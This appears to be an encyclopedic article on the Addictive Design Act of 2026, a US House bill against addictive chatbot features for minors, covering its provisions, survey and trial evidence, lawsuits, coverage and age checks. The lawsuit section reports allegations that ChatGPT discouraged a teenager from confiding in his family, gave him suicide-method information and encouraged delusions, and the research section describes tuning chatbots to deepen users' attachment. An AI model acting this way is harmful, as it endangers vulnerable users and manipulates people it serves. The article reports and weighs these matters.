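# The Addictive Design Act of 2026: a US bill against addictive chatbot features for minors

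## The bill, its sponsors and where it stands

The *Addictive Design Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would ban companies from offering anyone under 18 an AI chatbot with features designed to mimic human behaviour, build an emotional relationship or keep the user talking. Becca Balint, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced it on 27 July 2026 as H.R. 9948. Its cosponsors are fellow Democrats Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania, Tom Suozzi of New York and Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey. The bill would also set up a federal task force on chatbots and young people's mental health, fund research and outreach, and require chatbot companies to share data with the researchers. It is not law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

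### Chatbots and companions

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most of today's chatbots run on a large language model, a system that learns from enormous quantities of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. These chatbots compose each reply afresh, while older customer-service bots pick from answers written in advance. The bill's definition excludes those older bots. It covers any generative AI system that converses by text, sound or image in a way that is "not predetermined or scripted". People use ChatGPT, a familiar example, for homework, computer code and recipes, and some also use it to talk about their troubles.

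An AI companion is a narrower thing, a chatbot that a company builds or markets as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Replika is one of the better-known products of this kind. The underlying technology is much the same, and the line between the two can blur in use, since a teenager can treat a general-purpose chatbot as a confidant whatever its maker had in mind. Lawmakers have drawn the line in different places. The law that New York's governor signed in October applies to companion chatbots, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The European Commission's proposal of September 2026 has definitions broad enough to catch both dedicated companions and general-purpose chatbots, according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

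Balint's bill takes the broad approach. The word "companion" does not appear in it, and the same rule covers a homework helper and a virtual boyfriend, although some of the bill's supporters describe it as a measure against AI companions.

### What the bill contains

The bill has seven sections, the first of which gives only its title. Section 2 lists nine findings that Congress would adopt as its reasons for acting. They cover survey figures, wrongful-death lawsuits and the state laws already in force, and the last two are that keeping these features away from minors is "the only effective means" of dealing with the risk and that protecting minors from it is a compelling government interest. Section 3 creates the task force. Section 4 sets up two grant programmes, one for university research on chatbots and young people's mental health and one for non-profit and community organisations that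 would train parents and teachers to spot warning signs. Section 5 requires companies to give the grant-funded researchers the data they ask for, with identifying details removed. Section 6 contains the ban itself, limits on the data companies may collect when they check a user's age, and civil penalties that the Attorney General would impose. The definitions in section 7 largely determine what the ban would mean in practice, because they include six examples of an addictive design feature: typing bubbles, avatars, the use of personal information from earlier conversations, demands for payment or further engagement before a conversation can continue, conversations of more than two hours, and the impersonation of a real person.

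The President would have 60 days from enactment to form the task force. Its members would include the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, two academic researchers, two psychologists or clinical social workers, a psychiatrist, and a mental health professional who specialises in treating addiction. The group would elect its head and meet once a year. It would review the research and make nonbinding recommendations, including on how companies could recognise a young user who is becoming unhealthily attached to a chatbot.

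Congress would in effect ban the features first and study them afterwards. Section 6 has no start date, so the ban would apply from the day the bill became law. The task force would still be waiting for universities to carry out the studies it is supposed to review, and its report to Congress would not be due until a year after the last of them finished. There is a reasonable case for this order, since minors are using chatbots now and a research programme takes years. But if the research found that typing bubbles, for example, do no harm, neither the task force nor any agency could take them off the list, and Congress would have to amend the law.

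The bill's official long title mentions establishing a task force and grant programmes, but covers the ban only under the phrase "and for other purposes". News coverage gave the ban more prominence. The Indian news agency IANS opened its report of 28 July with the ban and mentioned the task force much further down.

Balint's website has a draft of the bill stamped 16 July 2026, eleven days before she introduced it. The draft's title, length (15 pages) and US Code citations match the Government Publishing Office's catalogue entry for the version that the U.S. House of Representatives received. A substantial rewrite between the two dates would probably have changed at least one of these, so the draft is a good guide to the bill as introduced, though small errors may have been corrected. For example, section 3 of the draft badly misspells "psychiatrist", and section 6 refers to "paragraph (1)"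 where the drafters evidently meant subsection (a).

The Office of Rep. Becca Balint published a two-page outline, *Addictive Design Act*, alongside the bill, but it is less reliable than the text, which is what Congress would enact. The outline puts the ban in section 5 and the definitions in section 6, each one section earlier than in the text. It has the task force conducting research, whereas the text only has it reviewing research by others. It also describes the penalty for breaking the ban as up to $5,000 for each young person affected, which IANS repeated. The text sets the penalty at $5,000 for each violation and counts a related series of events as one violation.

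### Balint's reasons and the bill's supporters

Balint argues mainly from the history of social media. "We can't make the same mistake with AI," she said in her office's press release, *Rep. Balint Introduces Legislation to Protect Kids from Addictive AI Chatbots*. She said technology companies "have spent years learning how to capture our attention," and she does not want them to use the same tactics on children who may be turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. She mentioned that she has two teenagers, and accused the technology and social media industry of caring more about profit than its users.

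Two worries about chatbots call for different remedies. The first is that a young person in crisis will confide in a chatbot that handles the conversation badly because its makers never designed it for that purpose. The second is that companies build chatbots to keep people using them. The ban addresses the second. A chatbot with no avatar, typing bubble or memory of past conversations would satisfy the listed examples but could still give a suicidal teenager a terrible answer, and nothing in section 6 requires it to do better. The bill addresses the first worry only through softer measures: research, training for parents and teachers, and the task force's advice on how companies might direct young users to professional help.

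The comparison with social media also fits some of the listed features better than others. Demanding more engagement before the conversation can continue seems to derive from the tricks that keep people scrolling. But if impersonating a dead relative does harm, that is presumably because the user responds to the chatbot as they would to a person, which is a different mechanism from an endless feed.

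Six organisations endorsed the bill, according to the press release, and their statements show that they did not all have the same bill in mind:

- Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, stressed accountability. Its director of federal AI policy, J.B. Branch, said that companies which "intentionally design AI to maximize attachment" must answer for the harms that predictably follow. His statement is one of those that speak of "AI companions".
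- The National Association of Social Workers praised the ban first and the research and outreach second. Its chief operating officer, Heidi McIntosh, was particularly worried about therapy chatbots, for which the bill has no separate rule.
- The Center for Health and Democracy welcomed the ban, the research and the help for parents and teachers together, and its director, Rachel Madley, urged Congress to pass the bill without delay.
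- The American Psychiatric Association listed the research and the expert task force before the prohibition. Its chief executive, Marketa Wills, said that AI could improve mental health care, but should never replace the relationship between physician and patient.
- The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention did not mention the ban. Laurel Stine, its head of policy, praised the research and the training, and said it was critical to "better understand" how design features may affect young people.
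- The Clinical Social Work Association endorsed the bill, but the press release has no statement from it. The two-page summary leaves it out of the list of supporters, perhaps because it signed on late.

These endorsements show political backing but are little evidence of whether a typing bubble hurts anybody. The suicide prevention foundation works closest to the crisis that Balint describes, and it is the one that treated the effect of design features as an open question. That position is in tension with the bill's finding that only restricting those features works.

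### Progress in Congress

A House member can introduce a bill without a vote or anyone's permission by handing in the text, which the clerks then number. H.R. 9948 was one of 30 bills introduced on 27 July, when the House met only from 9:30 to 9:32 in the morning, according to the Congressional Record (2026), the official account of proceedings. House rules also require a sponsor to name the constitutional power behind a bill. Balint cited Article I, Section 8, the general list of Congress's powers, without choosing a clause. The most likely one is the power to regulate commerce between the states.

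The Speaker then referred H.R. 9948 to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and additionally to the Committee on Education and Workforce, each to consider the provisions within its jurisdiction. The second committee presumably received the bill because it includes grants to universities and training for teachers. The bill did not go to the House Judiciary Committee, even though the Attorney General would enforce the ban and the bill lists that committee among the possible recipients of the task force's report.

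Most bills go no further than referral to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, at which witnesses testify, or a markup, at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full House. If the House passes the bill, the Senate must pass it too, and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The bill authorizes $3 million for the research grants and $5 million for outreach over fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but this only permits the spending. If the bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money through separate appropriations acts, and it often appropriates less than it has authorized, or nothing.

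H.R. 9948 does not appear to have moved since July. At the end of August, the legislation tracker PolicyRisk still listed it as introduced on its page *Addictive Design Act of 2026*, with the three original cosponsors and no recorded votes. There is no sign of a hearing, a markup or a fourth cosponsor since then. Members may add their names to a bill at any time, and a long list of cosponsors can help persuade a committee chair that it deserves attention. On the day Balint introduced H.R. 9948, 15 members signed on to another bill, H.R. 9417, according to the Congressional Record.

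This is partly because the bill has four Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones. Republicans hold the majority in the 119th Congress, so they chair the committees and control what reaches the floor, and a bill without Republican support starts with low priority. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, did take a broader children's online safety bill to the House floor (Congressional Record, *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*). Rival chatbot bills also appeared within weeks of Balint's. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee announced one on 9 July in *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy* (2026), and the Office of Sen. Andy Kim announced another, with a Republican co-author, on 30 July in *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026).

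The Addictive Design Act has little time left to pass. A bill dies if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. On 24 November, Oliver (2026), in *Balint introduces bill on data privacy protections, tech guidelines for schools*, counted 40 days left in the current Congress, which puts its end at 3 January 2027. Oliver was reporting on a newer Balint bill, on student data. Members often introduce bills this late in a Congress to put a text on record for the next one.

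Balint or any other member could reintroduce the chatbot bill in January. It would start from the beginning, with a new number and a new referral, and some of its dates would have to change because fiscal year 2027 began in October. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections improves the bill's chances in committee, where it is now stuck. Members of Balint's own party would chair both committees and are already inclined to listen to her, so a hearing is a good deal more likely. The victory helps less at later stages, because Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, and he has brushed off concerns about AI and warned states against regulating it, as Levy reported. Children's safety may be an exception, since a Republican senator has put his name to a companion chatbot bill, but no Republican has yet cosponsored Balint's.

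## What is known about minors' dependence on chatbots

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives begins its case for a ban with a proposed finding, attributed to Common Sense Media, that 12% of teenagers in 2025 "used an AI chatbot for mental health support". The findings then conclude that chatbots pose "a considerable risk" to young people's mental health. The 12% figure is reasonably well supported, although the survey behind it was about something slightly different. The conclusion is harder to judge, mainly because almost all the good experiments have been done with adults.

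### Where the 12% comes from

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families and campaigns for children's safety online, published the 12% figure in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the report between 30 April and 14 May 2025. About two-thirds came from a panel that NORC builds by sampling households at random. The other 341 came from a commercial panel that people choose to join, and NORC weighted the combined answers to match the teenage population. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points overall and somewhat smaller for the 12% figure.

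The survey asked, "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?" Respondents could tick several answers, and 12% ticked emotional or mental health support. The bill's drafters changed "AI companions" to "AI chatbots". The difference is fairly small, because the definition shown to respondents included ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager uses them as companions. But it excluded tools that just answer questions, so a girl who had asked ChatGPT how to stop a panic attack, and never thought of it as a companion, could truthfully have left the box empty. The figure could also overstate use for mental health support, since "emotional support" covers complaining about a bad day at school.

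A better source for the bill's sentence appeared five months before Balint introduced the bill. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in September and October 2025. They asked about chatbots without mentioning companions, and 12% of the teenagers said they had used one for emotional support or advice. The match with the drafters' figure is partly luck, because the questions differed, but it suggests that their figure is about right. Far more teenagers had used chatbots to look for information (57%) or to get help with schoolwork (54%).

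The Pew survey casts doubt on the headline number in Robb and Mann's report for Common Sense Media, that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. McClain and colleagues found that only 64% used chatbots of any kind, though companions are supposed to be a narrower category. The wording differed, but a gap in that direction probably means that many respondents counted ordinary chatbot use, as Robb and Mann warned. Their other results are also less alarming than the headline: 33% of all teenagers reported any social or relationship use, and 80% of those who had used companions spent more time with their friends than with the companions. Four months later, Common Sense Media (2025) nevertheless stated in a press release that three in four teenagers used AI "for companionship", which its own survey does not support.

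### How many use chatbots for support

Other surveys mostly give higher figures. In a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, about 13% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used generative AI for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review for paediatricians, cites an estimate of nearly one in five adolescents. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a survey by another non-profit, the Rithm Project, in which 18% of teenagers used AI for personal and relational support.

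The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or just under a third of all the children surveyed. The share rose from 29% of users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Discussing feelings is a broader measure than getting support, and more than a third of the children who had done it did so less than once a month, so the figure does not show a tripling since 2025. When asked where they would turn first with a personal problem, 5% of all the children chose a chatbot, 32% a friend and 56% a trusted adult.

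Some evidence supports the bill's second finding, that general-purpose chatbots are not designed for a young person in crisis. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with a Stanford psychiatry laboratory in 2025 and concluded that all four often failed to recognise mental health conditions, though they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide. All four companies have since released new models. In the 2026 survey, 39% of the children who had talked to AI about their feelings said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support.

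### Measuring dependence

None of these shares measures dependence, since a teenager may ask a chatbot about a break-up once and never again. To measure dependence, researchers usually have people rate how much they agree with a set of statements, then average the ratings. Scales for emotional dependence cover comfort, closeness and distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Scales for compulsive or "problematic" use draw on research into gambling and gaming, and include statements about, for example, having tried and failed to cut down or having neglected other things.

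The scores are useful for comparing groups, but using them to count dependent people requires a cut-off, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review, describes a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which the researchers treated scores from 8 to 10 as heavy dependence and reported a rate of 8.3%. Starting the range at 7 or 9 would have given a different rate, and there is no established diagnosis against which to check which cut-off is correct.

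Common Sense Media used a rougher method in its 2026 survey. It counted a child as showing signs of dependency for any one of these answers:

- Going without AI for a month would be very or somewhat hard (20% of users).
- Starting or finishing homework is difficult without AI (16% of those who use it for homework).
- AI sometimes seems to understand the child better than most people do (11% of users).

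By this count, 29% of young AI users showed at least one sign, and 4% showed all three. The 29% may include people who have no relationship with a chatbot, because the survey's definition of AI included search summaries and writing assistants such as Grammarly. A boy who dreads writing an essay without Grammarly would count. Only the last statement is close to the bill's subject. Among those who had discussed their feelings with AI, 25% agreed with it, compared with 3% of those who never had.

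### Whether it is an addiction

The bill uses the word "addiction" more freely than psychiatry does. It does not define the term, though it would have the task force advise on "addiction to use of an AI chatbot". The ban would apply whether or not any child is addicted.

No diagnostic manual recognises an addiction to chatbots. As Nagata and colleagues explain, the closest conditions are gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization lists in its classification of diseases, and internet gaming disorder, which the American psychiatric manual includes only as a condition for further study. Under the WHO's definition, a person must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and carried on despite the damage, normally for a year or more, and the pattern must seriously impair everyday life. An average questionnaire score provides little information about most of these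 criteria.

In the interview studies that Nagata and colleagues reviewed, some young people describe distress when they stop using chatbots, a need for more and more use, lost sleep, and relapse after trying to quit. Researchers disagree about what explains these accounts. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents who depend on AI, contrasts the model of behavioural addiction with that of compensatory use, in which people use a technology to make up for something missing elsewhere in their lives. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* warns against treating dependence on a chatbot as automatically a problem, since people also rely on chatbots for practical help.

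The effect of a law that removes chatbot features depends on why minors become dependent. If the product creates the craving, a less engaging chatbot should reduce it. If a child uses the chatbot because he is lonely and has nobody to talk to, removing features won't change that, and he may switch to another app or keep using the less engaging one. Both explanations can be true of different children, or of the same child at different times.

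*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### Experiments on adults

In the best-known trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave 981 adults a chatbot for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use before and after.

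The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition. Heavy use may be harmful, as people often cite this result to show, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, and people who were having a miserable month may simply have talked to the chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could have had other causes.

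A later British experiment comes closer to the bill's concern because it varied how much a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and alter. They found a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to this behavior, and could set its strength from −1 to +1. Adding it made the model warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings and experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,506 others had a single conversation for comparison.

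At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session this lead had fallen to 4 points, but attachment had grown. Averaged over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between wanting and liking, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

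Across all versions of the chatbot, attachment grew while enjoyment fell in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, an estimated one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, the estimate was one more for every 11 people. A person could show the pattern because two sets of ratings drifted in opposite directions over four weeks, with no trouble at work or at home, so these figures are not rates of illness.

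The researchers combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one score, which was about the same for people who used warm and cold versions of the chatbot. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is tiny. Loneliness and social contact showed no clear difference either. People felt better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed personal problems with the chatbot ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British politics with it, apparently because the latter group had improved.

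This is decent evidence that a company can make adults more attached to a chatbot by changing how it talks, and that they gain no lasting benefit from it, but not that the typical adult is harmed within a month. The strongest attachment came at a moderate dose of 0.5, and the researchers put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly warm. The researchers also varied memory, which is the only one of the bill's six examples that describes something they changed. A friendly manner of speaking could only fall under the general words of the definition.

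In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Both companies chose their own measures and analysed their own data. Neither gave a figure for minors, and Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use Claude.

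### Relief from loneliness

Some studies have found benefits. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes an experiment in which people who talked to Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. They were also less socially anxious and more confident in company. Five months is long for this research, since most trials stop after a few weeks.

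Other experiments have been less encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports on 296 first-semester university students, who are about as close in age to minors as trial participants usually are. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

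A small experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, also used journaling as the comparison and measured dependence. Average dependence scores were 2.66 after friendly chats with AI and 2.61 after journaling, which is no real difference. Taken with the British trial, this suggests that a few weeks with a friendly chatbot does most adults little lasting good or harm. These results don't show whether a small group is helped or harmed much more than most.

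In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites this as a reason to study such products carefully before dismissing them. Nobody can know what those 30 students would have done without Replika, and the same difficulty arises in the lawsuits that blame chatbots for harm.

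### Studies of adolescents

Research on minors themselves consists mostly of surveys at a single point in time, which can show that lonely teenagers use chatbots more but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a similar pattern in a study of Danish high school students, where those who used chatbots for company or support were lonelier and had less support from other people. These students also said that loneliness and low mood prompted them to open the app, so at least part of the link comes from loneliness leading to chatbot use.

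The largest study to follow adolescents over time supports the same conclusion. According to the scoping review, Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on AI in the second, largely through a wish to escape, but dependence in the first survey did not predict worse mental health later. On this evidence, dependence looks more like a symptom of distress than a cause of it, roughly as one would expect from the compensatory account. However, the result is about averages, and two surveys could easily miss serious harm to a few adolescents.

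*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented or famous characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up their AI companionship had less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Friendships can fade over a year, so the study could have detected an effect that four-week trials would miss. But nearly two-thirds of the participants had dropped out by the second survey, they had chosen to use the app rather than being assigned to it, and the study was not specifically about adolescents.

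*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted Reddit discussions of chatbots by or about teenagers into 53 topics, among them comfort, attachment, role-play and trouble at school. The constant availability that makes a companion comforting at two in the morning also appears in the accounts of overreliance. People who post about a chatbot are presumably more involved with it than most users, so the study shows what can happen but not how often it does.

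The link between AI use and mental health seems to depend a good deal on the purpose of use. Nagata and colleagues found that using AI for company or emotional support is associated with poorer mental health, while using it to learn or find information is generally unrelated to poor mental health or even associated with better mental health. Much of that evidence comes from university students. If it holds for younger people, it is a reason not to treat a homework helper and a virtual boyfriend alike, as the bill does.

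Comparable trials on minors are missing. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) argues that findings from adults do not automatically carry over to adolescents, but that they make it reasonable to hypothesize that very human-like systems harm them. Teenagers can be expected to be more vulnerable because their self-control is still developing, they care a great deal about others' opinions, and many mental disorders first appear at about 14. Researchers writing in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* worry that chatbots could disturb how teenagers learn to handle relationships, but they also see potential benefits for emotional development, according to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

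Little data exists to test this reasoning. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants ended up slightly more dependent, contrary to what one might expect, but a trend among adults is a poor guide to 14-year-olds. No trial has randomly assigned minors to chatbots with and without the features in question and followed them for longer than a month. Such a trial is difficult to run ethically. Until one is done, the size of the effect on minors is a guess, and the bill's "considerable risk" is a judgement about how much to worry given that uncertainty.

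### The lawsuits

The bill's fourth finding says that families have filed wrongful-death suits "alleging" that a chatbot played a role in their child's suicide. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot did in the two best-known cases.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at the age of 14. She alleged that he had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, that he withdrew from his family and ordinary life, and that the company had designed the product to affect children this way. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Character Technologies expressed its sympathy, said it had added protections for young users and argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Google said it had played no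 part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms they did not publish, so no jury weighed the evidence about what caused his death. Robb and Mann had already listed Setzer's death among the "well documented" dangers of companions, but while his attachment was well documented, its role in his death was the issue in the lawsuit.

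*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general-purpose chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to the complaint, it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. The Raines blame design choices including memory and human-like expressions of empathy, both similar to features Balint's bill covers. They also blame OpenAI for not ending conversations about self-harm, which the bill would not require companies to do.

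OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safety measures and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the cause of his death by then.

The chat logs are similar to a medical case report, in which a doctor describes an unexpected reaction to a drug and others then check whether it happens more often than chance would predict. They are better than most case reports in one respect, because they record what the chatbot told a boy in danger. If it gave him information about suicide methods, that is a serious failure whatever else was going on in his life. But the logs cannot show whether he would have lived without the chatbot. With 64% of American teenagers using chatbots, some of those who die by suicide will have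 used one shortly before, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. The complaint also contains the parts of the record that the family's lawyers selected, and OpenAI's answer contains the parts that suit OpenAI.

State governments also sued chatbot companies in 2026. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January, and Florida's sued OpenAI in June. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Because these suits are largely about what the company told the public, the states could conceivably win without proving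 that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

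## Which chatbots, companies and users the bill covers

The bill would treat companion apps, like the one Sewell Setzer used, the same as general-purpose assistants, like the one Adam Raine used. Its definition of an AI chatbot is broad but excludes scripted bots. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a covered entity as a person who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" an AI chatbot to minors, and in federal law "person" normally includes companies. A minor is anyone under 18 who resides in the United States.

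The definitions contain no minimum company size and no exemptions. A two-person start-up would have the same duties as OpenAI, whatever its chatbot is for and whether or not it charges users. Protection depends on where a user lives, so the bill would cover a 16-year-old who lives in Vermont and is on holiday in Paris, but not a French tourist of the same age in New York.

A company can fall under these definitions without breaking the law. The ban applies only to chatbots with addictive design features, so a company may offer a chatbot without them to anyone.

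### How the definitions apply

The bill clearly covers general assistants, companion apps and homework tutors that run on a language model, since it has no exception for education.

Whether the bill covers a shop's customer service bot depends on how the bot works. The bill excludes a menu that offers "track my parcel" and "return an item", but it covers a language model doing the same job, even if customers never confide in it. It is less clear whether the bill covers a bot that uses a language model to work out what the customer wants but sends only replies that an employee wrote beforehand. The system is generative, but the conversation is arguably predetermined, so the shop would have a decent case that the bot falls outside the definition.

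The same distinction applies to toys and games. The bill covers a doll that speaks lines from a language model, because the definition includes audio, but not one that plays recorded phrases. A game may have both kinds of character, such as a blacksmith whose lines a writer wrote and a travelling companion whose lines a language model generates.

The covered entity is less clear for the toy. The manufacturer is one, but the words "otherwise makes available" could also cover the company that supplies the language model, the shop that sells the toy and, for a chatbot on a phone, the app store. Read literally, they even cover someone who gives the toy as a present. No Attorney General is likely to pursue that person, and a court would probably limit the phrase to businesses, but the drafters could have done that themselves in a few words.

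A school that gives its pupils a chatbot makes it available to minors, and so does the company that runs the chatbot. A private school is a "person" in the legal sense. Whether a public school district is one is less certain, because courts presume that the word excludes state governments but have often applied it to local ones.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit the definitions worst. A downloaded model cannot converse until a program loads it, and that program usually provides the typing bubble, the avatar and the stored memories. The developer of a free chat program is therefore more likely to be a covered entity than the model's developer, though a hobbyist abroad would be unlikely to face enforcement by the Attorney General. If a 15-year-old runs a model on his own computer, no company sees his conversations, so nobody can check his age.

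### Whether to go beyond companions

The best reason to cover general-purpose chatbots is that teenagers do not use products only as intended. Raine, for example, started by using a chatbot for schoolwork. A definition based on purpose would also tempt companies to change their marketing. An app could stop calling its characters friends and present itself as a tool for writing fiction.

The argument against a broad definition is that it burdens products that pose little danger. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, makes this objection to an earlier Senate bill, the original CHAT Act. That bill was meant to cover companion chatbots, but according to ITIF, its wording would have included Siri and Amazon's Echo, and its rules against emotional attachment would have applied to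 shop bots, where the risk of dependence is negligible. The objection applies more strongly to Balint's bill, because her definition does not try to single out companions.

The argument for broad coverage is convincing for general assistants but weak for retail chatbots. Congress could exempt retail chatbots, as another House bill does, and still cover ChatGPT.

### No need to know a user's age

The ban applies whether or not a company knows that a user is a minor. Section 6 forbids companies from making the features available to minors, without a qualifier such as "knowingly". If a company gives a 17-year-old the features because it believed the false birth date she entered, it has broken the law on a plain reading. So has a company whose terms of service exclude minors, as Anthropic's do, if minors use its chatbot anyway. A court might require some knowledge or carelessness before allowing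 a penalty, but the text offers little support for that.

Colorado's privacy law has a milder rule, which gives a platform extra duties towards a user if it knows that the user is under 18 or wilfully disregards the fact. Georgetown Law (2025) examined what this standard could mean for Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI, and identified five practices that bear on users' ages, including asking for a birth date at sign-up and sending age-related data over the network. Companies that hold such information could not easily claim ignorance under Colorado's rule. The stricter rule in Balint's bill therefore matters mainly when a company has honestly mistaken a minor for an adult.

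The bill does not require age checks, but it does regulate them. A company that uses "appropriate age verification technology" to comply must collect no more data than is "strictly necessary" to determine a user's age, and must delete the data within 24 hours of reviewing them. The bill defines neither "appropriate" nor "age verification technology". It also gives no protection to a company that checks ages carefully but fails to identify a minor.

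A company whose chatbot is open to the public therefore has two main ways to comply. It can give everyone the restricted version, or it can check everyone's age, including adults', because it cannot identify the minors otherwise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised a similar Senate bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, predicting that companies would respond to protections for minors by putting age gates in front of all users. It proposed giving everybody the same protection instead. That approach suits privacy rules, since adults lose little when a company keeps less of their data, but it suits Balint's bill less well because many adults like having a chatbot that remembers them.

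Companies would probably drop some features for everyone and check ages to keep others for adults. A company could drop the typing bubble, which adds very little, but it would rather check ages than remove memory, which paying customers value highly.

### How age checks work

An identity document is the most exact way to check a user's age. The user photographs a driving licence or passport and takes a selfie. Software checks that the document looks genuine, reads the date of birth and compares the document's photo with the selfie. But about 9% of American adults have no valid driving licence, according to Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, and some of them have no other suitable document.

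Facial age estimation requires only a camera. The user takes a selfie, sometimes in several poses to prove that a live person is present, and a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age. These estimates are unstable. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran algorithms on a one-minute video for *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a continuing series of tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The man in the video talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses, and his estimated age went up and down as he did so. Companies allow for such errors by setting the pass mark above 18. With a pass mark of 25, the system accepts anyone who looks 25 or older and sends everyone else to a second check, such as an identity document.

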